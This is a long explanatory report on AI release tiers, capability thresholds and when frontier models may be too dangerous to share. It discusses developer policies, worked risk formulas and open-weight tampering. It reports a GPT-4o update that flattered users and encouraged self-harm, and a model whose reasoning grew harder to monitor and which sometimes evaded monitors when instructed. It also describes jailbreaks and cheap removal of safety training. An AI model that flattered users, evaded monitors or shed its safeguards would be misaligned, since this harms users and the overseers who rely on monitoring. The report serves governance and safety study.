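# Could Some AI Models Become Too Capable to Release? Safe Access Tiers and the Consequences for Everyone Outside the Developing Companies

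## What would make an AI model unreleasable?

Companies that train frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models so far, decide how the rest of the world may use them. A company can publish a model for anyone to download, run it on its own computers and sell access, admit a few approved organisations, or keep it for its own staff. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, asks whether some models will eventually become too capable for any tier of openness to be safe, leaving most of the world without them. The paper describes this outcome as a natural result of careful risk policy and possibly the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree on it. The question became practical in April 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,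 withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its jump in capability.

Özcan and her co-authors wrote about models that people can download. The tiers they discussed run from ordinary public download, through downloads for credentialed researchers, to "sandboxes", in which researchers work with a model without holding a copy. A model too dangerous for any of these tiers might still reach millions of people as an online service, so a definition that covers everyone outside the developing companies has to include online services too. Under that definition, a model is unreleasable when every tier that reaches outsiders carries more risk than the people responsible will accept at the time.

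Whether a model is judged too dangerous to release depends heavily on what assessors compare its risk with. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Meta's safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses a related test. It covers a catastrophic outcome only if nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. That baseline excludes existing AI models. Including them lowers the estimate of added risk, which falls further each time a rival releases a comparable model. Two assessors can therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree on whether it is fit for release.

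### The release tiers

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are the expensive part of the product, and they fit in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. An open-weights release lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch, so such a release is not the same as open source in the older software sense.

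The release tiers differ in who may use the model and in what the developer can do after letting them in.

| Release tier | Who can use the model | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it patch the model? | Can it revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted hosted access | Approved people or organisations | Yes, and it knows who they are | Yes | Yes |
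| Public hosted access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Yes, across a very large number of users | Yes | Yes |
| Gated download | Approved recipients, each with a copy | Not directly | Only if the recipient installs the update | Weakly, through contracts or licence keys that expire |
| Open weights | Anyone | No | It can publish a new version, but old copies remain | No |

The order is based on how much of a release the developer can still undo, rather than how many people it reaches. A gated download may go to a few hundred laboratories and a public hosted model to many millions of people, but the download is harder to take back because any recipient can pass on the file.

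*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why the dividing line falls between hosting a model and letting people download it. A file of weights is both information that people can copy and share and a tool that they can use. Hosted access, in which the model runs on its provider's computers, lets people use the tool without getting a copy of the weights. The provider can then set rules about use and enforce them. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, permitted harmless uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and left sensitive uses such as writing social media posts to case-by-case review. OpenAI could watch for violations, block users who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

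Publishing only part of the information gives no such control. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could run the chatbot only if they found a substitute for that code, whether they meant to use it well or badly.

Gated download is the most disputed tier. Özcan and colleagues recommended it for models that pass a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, and they pointed to medical data repositories, which admit vetted researchers and hold them to security standards. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) considered gating useful but unreliable, since researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot see whether they have lent a password or passed on the weights. Weights can also leak before their planned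 release, as Stable Diffusion's did within 12 days of Stability AI offering the image generator as a hosted model.

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it loses all control over them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists, among the distinctive properties of open-weight models, that developers can neither withdraw access nor monitor and moderate use. The benefits of open weights come from the same lack of control, since people can adapt the model to their own needs and run it privately, whether or not the developer approves of the purpose.

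Vetted access sits near the closed end, but the version vetted users get is often more dangerous than the public one. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. The developer relaxes the safeguards meant to stop harmful use (trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans) and relies instead on knowing who the user is. With internal deployment, nobody outside the company has access. Solaiman noted that outsiders may not know the model exists. The developer then controls every lever in the table, and nobody else can check how it uses them.

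### From a gradient of access to a ceiling on capability

The five tiers condense Solaiman's older gradient, which has six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is a matter of timing. OpenAI used it in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. Solaiman also treated whether to screen users as a separate choice from how to deliver the model. The tiers in the table combine those two choices and leave out timing.

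Shevlane asked how developers should structure people's interaction with a model, whereas earlier debate had been about which files to publish. An obvious objection is that this approach gives a great deal of power to companies with something to sell. Shevlane accepted that concern but doubted that open release would resolve it, because people who download a model can use it as they like but have no say over how others use it. Shevlane proposed that governments or independent bodies set the terms of access.

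Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, took up that remedy and added an upper limit. Under their scheme, regulators such as AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models, would sort models into three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers deliberately limited models with open weights and anonymous use. "AI for Exploration" covers stronger models for research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is for vetted organisations only, with logged use and no public download.

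A regulator would score a system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and a combination of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The system would then go in the highest tier that any axis indicates. A tutoring program able to acquire resources and launch copies of itself would go in the frontier tier, even though its purpose is educational.

Above the frontier tier stands what Toh and Jain call the Capability Boundary, past which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access regime. They also give the permitted breadth of access a formula. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). Let R be the expected harm, which rises with capability, autonomy and stakes and falls with the strength of the controls. Controls weaken as X grows. If r is the most risk the regulator will tolerate, the permitted breadth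 B is

B = the largest X for which R ≤ r.

As capability rises, R increases at every value of X, and B falls. If X = 0 means that only the developer uses the model, there are two limiting cases. If X = 0 is the only value that keeps the risk tolerable, the model is unreleasable in the sense defined above. If no value does, the developer should not have the model either. Toh and Jain treat these cases as one, because their curve for B reaches zero at the same boundary past which they rule out building the system. Their scheme leaves hardly any room for a model that is safe enough to keep but too dangerous to share, although most of the current argument is about such models.

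The formula describes the problem but cannot yet be used to decide a case. Toh and Jain call their curves illustrative, and they take the boundary's position from a companion proposal, published by their own foundation, on the point at which humans would lose control. They concede that the science of evaluation, which any regulator would have to rely on, is young.

### Unsafe for whom?

Three dangers matter here. Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with a model's help, for instance by having it write code for a cyberattack. Loss of control is harm from a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Theft of the weights gives the thief a private copy without any safeguards the developer built around the original.

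Restricting access reduces some of these dangers more than others. It helps most directly against misuse, because a smaller group of better-known users will include fewer people with bad intentions. It may do little to prevent loss of control. Meta judges that loss of control "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment", including internal use, whereas it expects cyber and biological catastrophes to come more often from hostile users of released models. The weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. So when someone calls a model too dangerous to release, it matters which danger they mean, and they could be making any of four claims.

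The mildest claim is that a model is unsafe to release as open weights, because published weights cannot be recalled. Its developer could still sell access to everyone through a hosted service. However, a developer's decision to keep its weights private is poor evidence that releasing them would be unsafe, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep them private. Shevlane observed that such reasons partly explained OpenAI's handling of GPT-3.

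A stronger claim is that the model is unsafe for the public in any form. To claim this, the developer has to believe that its safeguards would fail too often against a large and mostly unknown group of users, some of them skilled and persistent. Vetted organisations might still use the model, as they did with Mythos Preview.

If a model is unsafe for any outsider to use, then vetting users doesn't make it safe. Approved users could leak their access or have it stolen, or the danger could be independent of the user's intentions. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that people inside both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models publicly and reserve them for internal deployment. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, which is good evidence that the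 debate is happening but much weaker evidence about the models.

The last claim is that the model is unsafe even for its maker. If so, keeping it inside the company doesn't solve the problem, and the remedy is to stop training it or to deny the company's own staff access to it. Mills found that this claim was being discussed too, and that some insiders argued companies should train no new models at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

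Developers' written policies already allow for this distinction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists conditions for halting deployment separately from conditions for halting development. Both depend on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protections or a halt. In Meta's policy, a "high" rating restricts deployment, and a "critical" rating also restricts further development. An earlier version committed Meta to stop developing a model if it could not mitigate the model's critical risk, but the looser current version allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

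Evidence for a milder claim does not establish a stronger one. A demonstration that people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model is weak evidence that they could do the same to a hosted copy, and a jailbreak of a public chatbot (a prompt that gets round its safeguards) is weak evidence of what twenty vetted hospitals would do with it.

### Delay, refusal and partial release

To say that a model cannot be released yet is a judgement about present safeguards. Anthropic took this position on its Mythos-class models, saying that it hoped to offer their capabilities to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. To say that a model can never be released is a much stronger claim, because it assumes that no future safeguard will be adequate and that the world will not become better able to absorb the harm. Özcan and colleagues left room for change,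 suggesting that better tools for tracing and watermarking might one day allow the release of models that are too risky now. Some of the insiders in Mills's report thought the control problem was fixable, while others were unconvinced.

The difference between delaying a model's release and never releasing it may be smaller than it sounds for people outside the developing companies. If each new model is held back until its successor exists, every model is eventually released, but outsiders are always at least one generation behind.

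A developer can also withhold a capability and release the rest of the model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities into a rival. When they detect one, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this affects under 5% of sessions. Most users therefore don't have access to the model's hacking skills, and biologists, for now, don't have access to most of its biology capabilities. Claude Mythos 5, available to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

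This is far more precise than what OpenAI could do in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2 and released smaller ones that were worse at everything, harmful or not. But it works only while the developer hosts the model, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the classifiers. A developer who wants to publish the weights has to remove the ability from the model itself, and Özcan and colleagues describe the methods for doing that as early-stage. Filtering by topic also works better for some dangers than others. A filter can be built to recognise requests for attack code, but long-range planning and skill at detecting tests aren't tied to any topic, and a model would use them in ordinary office work as readily as in forbidden tasks.

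## Why might rising capability leave no safe way to release a model?

Filters, vetting and monitoring let a developer share a dangerous model with some people and not others, or share only part of what it can do. The argument that these measures will eventually run out has three premises and a conclusion:

1. As models become more capable, one successful misuse can do more harm.
2. At every release tier, safeguards fail against some share of malicious users.
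3. The expected harm that people will tolerate from a model does not grow with its capability.
4. Release tiers therefore become unsafe one after another, starting with open weights, until none that reaches outsiders is left.

The conclusion follows only if safeguards also improve more slowly than the potential harm grows, and much of the disagreement is about whether they do.

### Testing the premises

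A lack of skill has long limited who can carry out a catastrophic attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that widely available AI hackers and virologists would lower that barrier for terrorists and small hostile states. Two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show how the harm could grow. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon with effects comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

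The change has already begun in computer security. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, can discover unknown flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. An attacker with unrestricted use of such a model needs far less skill than before. However, the premise is about particular skills, since a model can become much better at translation without making any attack worse.

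Safeguards sometimes fail. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and people who use a hosted model can look for ways around them. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard against biological misuse but gives no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider can ban most people long before their hundredth attempt, so the share of malicious people who get through is a better measure than the share of harmful requests that do.

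A fixed risk tolerance is more an ideal than current practice. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a report on a meeting of experts at Oxford about how to sort AI systems by expected harm, gives an example in which a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. If such a limit is set in advance, a more capable model has to meet the same limit as a weaker one. But *Risk Tiers* notes that choosing the limit is a political question, which governments have so far left to the companies, and companies can change their limits. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

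### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. Let N be the number of malicious people who reach a model, f the share of them who get past its safeguards, and D the expected harm from each unblocked attempt. D combines the chance that the attempt works with the damage it does if it works. The expected harm E from misuse is then

E = N × f × D.

Suppose people will tolerate one unit of expected harm from a model. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

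| Release tier | Malicious people who reach the model (N) | Share who get past safeguards (f) | Expected harm (E) | Unsafe when D passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 × D | 0.001 |
| Public hosted access | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 × D | 0.1 |
| Vetted hosted access | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 × D | 5 |
| Internal deployment | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 × D | 10 |

An N of 0.2 means a one-in-five chance that the company employs one malicious person with access. That person would have a better chance of success than a vetted outsider, because staff often work with fewer restrictions.

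As D rises, the tiers become unsafe in order from the top of the table down. Public hosted access stays safe up to a hundred times as much potential harm as open weights, and vetted access up to fifty times as much as public hosted access. Internal use stays safe up to only twice as much as vetted access. Between D = 5 and D = 10, the company can safely keep the model but cannot safely share it with anyone, which makes it an unreleasable model. Above D = 10, the company should not use it either. If harm grows quickly with capability, a developer could go from 5 to 10 within one or two generations of models.

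Gated download is missing from the table because its position depends on how likely a copy is to leak. If two malicious people receive copies and nobody passes the file on, expected harm, E, is 2 × D and the tier stays safe until D reaches 0.5, a higher limit than for public hosted access. If there is a 1% chance that a copy leaks to everyone, E rises to about 12 × D and the tier is safe only until D reaches about 0.08, slightly below the limit for public hosted access.

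### If safeguards keep pace

The table's result depends mostly on the assumption that the failure rate stays constant while the potential harm grows. Suppose instead that the failure rate of public hosted access falls tenfold whenever D rises tenfold. At D = 0.01 with a failure rate of 1%, expected harm is 0.1. It is still 0.1 at D = 0.1, where the failure rate is 0.1%, and at D = 10, where the rate is 0.001%. Because expected harm never rises, the public tier stays open however capable the model becomes.

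If safeguards improve more slowly than D rises, they only delay the point at which no safe release is possible. For example, if the failure rate falls by a factor of about three (the square root of ten) for each tenfold rise in D, expected harm still grows by about the same factor at each step and reaches the limit at D = 1 instead of 0.1.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), takes a hopeful view, arguing that the size of AI's risks depends on choices, including which safeguards developers build and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. Some evidence suggests that safeguards can improve as capability rises. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so the failure rate of that one layer of safeguards fell nearly fivefold. Nobody has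 a matching figure for how much more harm one successful attack with Astra could do, so it is impossible to say whether the safeguard improved faster than the potential harm grew.

Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. Testers need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. Real attacks are not independent random trials, and a new technique can suddenly raise the rate. So even if safeguards did keep pace with capability, a developer might be unable to show this before release.

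Better safeguards do nothing for open weights as long as users can remove them. That tier still closes when D passes 0.001.

### When the model itself is the danger

The formula so far covers only misuse. Adding a term M for the expected harm from the model's own misbehaviour gives

E = N × f × D + M.

In the simplest case, M is the same at every tier. If M is 0.5, it uses up half the tolerance, so each tier closes at half the value of D at which it would otherwise have closed. If M exceeds 1, every tier closes at the same time, including internal deployment. Loss of control would therefore not lead to the step-by-step move from open weights to vetted access expected under the misuse argument.

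Treating M as constant is a simplification. Wider use gives a model more chances to misbehave, but access to the company's own systems may let it do more damage. Anthropic considers sabotage most relevant in the near term to models that AI companies use heavily themselves, since those models could influence how the companies train and test later ones.

For misuse, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an acceptable level of remaining risk only before external deployment. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires this before high-risk internal deployment.

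### Risk compared with what?

One reply to the argument is that a developer should answer only for the marginal risk of its own release, rather than for expected harm, because malicious people have other tools, including other companies' models.

How much this reply helps depends on how well protected the alternatives are. If malicious users can already download an equally capable model with open weights, one more hosted model adds almost no risk. But if the alternative is a hosted model that blocks 99% of them, and the new model also blocks 99%, the share who get through at least one rises from 1% to nearly 2%, provided the two sets of safeguards fail independently. The second release then adds almost as much risk as the first. Google makes a similar distinction when it says that the added risk is likely to be low if other public models are as capable and "have few mitigations".

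The developer of the most capable model can do little to justify its release by arguing that the marginal risk is low, because no comparable model exists. Companies that follow can make that argument more easily. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. One developer's incautious release can therefore lower the standard for all the others.

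Small increases in risk also add up. If ten developers each release a model that adds 0.5 units of expected harm, every model passes a test that allows one unit per model, but total expected harm rises by five units. Caputo and colleagues pointed out that society accepts the combined risk from all the companies, while most discussion concerns each company's procedures. Anthropic has tried to limit its own use of the marginal risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe its competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its judgement.

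Some developers prevent this drift by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological threats compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for new chemical and biological weapons is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. Google defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, though it considers rivals' models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With a fixed baseline, a model cannot fall below a threshold just because others have caught up with it.

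### Defences and forgone benefits

The harm from an unblocked attempt depends on the target as well as the model. If software makers have already fixed the flaws a model can find, a criminal who uses it later will achieve less. OpenAI gave this as a reason to deploy models with advanced hacking skills, saying they should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while building one attack, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

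In the worked example, public hosted access is unsafe at D = 0.2, where expected harm is 2. If vetted defenders use the model first and their repairs bring D down to 0.05, expected harm falls to 0.5 and public hosted access becomes safe again. This works only if defenders get the model first, the flaws are fixable, and the owners of vulnerable systems install the repairs.

Defending against misuse is harder in biology than in software. Google recommends the same level of protection against theft of model weights at its cyber threshold and at its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but for different reasons. For cyberattacks, it cites automated defence and society's ability to adapt, and concludes that higher security is probably not justified. For weapons, it stresses how hard it is to build defences against some of the threats. A software company can send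 a fix to millions of computers in a day, but there is no comparably quick way to protect millions of people from a biological threat.

Another objection is that a fixed tolerance covers only the harm from releasing a model. Withholding it also does harm, because defenders stop fewer attacks and researchers take longer to find medicines. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded its restrictions would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

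On a cost-benefit view, the right release tier is the one with the greatest benefit after subtracting expected harm. When D = 0.2, as before, expected harm is 2 under public hosted access and 0.04 under vetted access. If public access would produce 5 units of benefit and vetted access only 1, public access is better (3 against 0.96), although it breaks the fixed limit. If vetted users could produce 4 of the 5 units, vetted access is better (3.96 against 3). To justify public release, a developer therefore has to show that the extra users would add more benefit than harm, not just that public release would do more good than harm overall.

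Weighing a model's benefits against its harms is sound in principle but hard to do. Caputo and colleagues favoured considering benefits but found that estimates are still too poor for a reliable comparison. The customers who benefit may also not be the people who suffer an attack, and a single total hides that difference. If a harm were large and irreversible enough, many people would refuse the risk even if the average outcome looked good. A firm limit makes most sense for harms of that kind, and cost-benefit reasoning for smaller, recoverable ones.

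### How developers turn the argument into rules

Companies do not publish figures for N, f or D. Their capability thresholds stand in for values of D. The protections required past a threshold are meant to reduce either f or the number of malicious people who reach the model. If the company cannot reduce these enough, a halting condition applies.

In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve published company policies had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The policies of the four large developers below differ in what they require and how firmly they require it.

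| Developer and version | Dangers covered by thresholds | Test for release | Rule on further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Company judges whether benefits justify the risks | Must delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | At the Critical level, the same test applies during development |
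| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Company's governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable | Requires adequate security for the weights |
| Meta, current version | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | A "high" rating restricts deployment | A "critical" rating restricts development unless risks are "within acceptable levels" |

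Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

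The commitments that replaced it apply to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies in a close race against less careful rivals, which is when outsiders would most want one. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, but has not promised to.

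Anthropic restricts the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models, even though its table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. A developer's thresholds are therefore a poor guide to which abilities it will withhold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had placed at Critical, because of its hacking ability. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It then judged them sufficient and released the model two days after the announcement, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

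In the terms of the worked example, OpenAI decided that the failure rate had fallen far enough to keep the public tier open at a higher D. That may be right, but outsiders cannot easily check it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor and respected security restrictions more reliably. It also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already said that the company needed a broader approach than its existing framework and would revise that framework.

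Of the four companies' policies, Google's is the most permissive about open release. It recommends a security level for the weights of any model that reaches one of its critical thresholds, but Google can accept a lower level, or none, if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". All four policies allow the company to refuse to release a model, and each company decides for itself whether the conditions for refusal are met.

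### Why thresholds are hard to set and measure

Some of the difficulty lies in the wording. One of OpenAI's two tests for the Critical level in cybersecurity is whether a model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI does not define "many". The public evidence it described in detail covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra broke into both. OpenAI could have argued that two systems were too few to count as many, but it chose the more cautious reading.

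Anthropic's threshold for automated research illustrates a deeper problem, because it depends on a rate of progress that nobody can observe. Among other conditions, AI progress must run at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI. If a year's work would normally bring a ninefold gain from computing power and better methods together, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain, since the company fits two years of progress into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, steady progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

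In November, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But a threshold is meant to identify when a model needs stronger protection, and Anthropic crossed this one without having a particular model to hold back.

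Testing can understate how dangerous a model is. Caputo and colleagues observed that a capability test gives only a lower bound, since a model may be able to do more than the testers got it to do. A test can also miss danger in a model whose abilities are uneven, and it does not measure what would happen if the safeguards failed. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the developer put into testing for it. Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI, which worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and then relied on experts to judge what the model could do against real software.

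Measurement is likely to improve faster for some dangers than for others. Caputo and colleagues considered cybersecurity promising because attackers will probably exploit weak systems before strong ones, and existing reporting systems will record many of the smaller incidents. Researchers can use those incidents to correct an estimate of D before the largest attacks become possible. For loss of control, there are no similar small cases to learn from, and the possible outcomes vary so widely that severity is hard to estimate.

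A developer could allow for these errors by acting well before a model reaches a threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommended such safety margins and argued that a company's plan for a model approaching an intolerable level of risk must include refusing to release it. Anthropic once tested its models early enough to leave a sixfold buffer, but removed that figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise number. A wider margin lowers the chance of releasing a dangerous model but raises the chance of withholding a safe one from people who would have benefited. The paper objected to leaving that choice to the company that wants to sell the model, noting that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. It proposed that governments, academics and civil society help to set the thresholds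 as well as check them.

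## Can the strongest models be released as open weights?

In the worked example, open weights were the first tier to close, on the assumption that every malicious user could get past the safeguards. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports that assumption. Refusals, filters and monitoring protect a hosted model, but none reliably works once someone has downloaded the weights. A developer can therefore publish weights safely only if the model lacks the dangerous ability and a determined person could not add it through further training. Researchers have partly achieved this for knowledge of biology in small models, but no published experiment has achieved it for hacking skills or for a frontier model.

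### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as open weights that August. People were soon downloading it more than three million times a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could not have undone the release.

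People can also discover a model's dangerous abilities long after its release. Casper and colleagues pointed out that a little extra training, or more time to reason, can make a model much more capable than advertised. If someone discovers such a technique a year after release, the company can test for the problem and tighten its safeguards only if it hosts the model. The decision to publish weights therefore has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

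A safety evaluation before release covers only the version the developer tested. Toh and Jain describe how users then train the model further, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper machines or connect it to tools, and upload the results for other people to alter again. Nobody has to test these derivatives, and some would fail the evaluation the original passed. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, put the number of shared derivatives at over 38,000 for Mistral's models, 140,000 for Meta's Llama and 160,000 for Alibaba's Qwen.

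The commentary offered those numbers as a sign of healthy experimentation, and most of the derivatives are probably harmless. But Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found that people had deliberately removed the safeguards from thousands of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Hundreds of these were versions of gpt-oss.

### Removing safety training

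Safety training mostly changes how a model responds to a harmful request. It leaves in place much of the knowledge the model would need to comply, which is why a little more training can undo the safety training. Toh and Jain cite early work that removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Another early study found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals by accident.

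Newer and broader tests have given the same result. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each. It limited how much general ability an altered model could lose, because an incompetent model is of little use to a criminal even if it agrees to every request. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Under the attack that damaged it most, each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for helpfulness with harmful requests, including the five that researchers had specially trained to resist attack.

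All 21 models were small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters (individual weights), and a small model that complies with a request for help with a weapon may be unable to give useful information. But larger models lose their refusals too. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b, which is more than ten times that size, further training that rewarded it for complying. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its score on a test of advanced science.

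Developers measure a model's resistance to tampering by how many steps of fine-tuning it can withstand, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues estimated that even a model able to withstand thousands of steps might cost an attacker only tens of dollars to alter.

Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its open-weights release in July 2026. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into a simulated company network.

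### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals will not bring out knowledge the model never learned. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In the worked example, filtering lowers D, the harm from an unblocked attempt, rather than the share of people who get past the safeguards.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and comparing the effects of filtered and unfiltered data. The first filtering stage flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect ones. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about one in twelve of the total. A milder version used a second program, late in training, to keep flagged documents that were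 harmless. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format that did not show the choices side by side. Their performance in other subjects did not measurably suffer. Their scores on the weapons-related biology stayed low through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

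The protection failed when the researchers put a passage containing the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models could find the answer and use it. A user could supply such passages automatically by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a person with that tool could also read the material directly, so the model might add little. That is reassuring for facts that are easy to find and understand, but less so for material a novice would need help to interpret.

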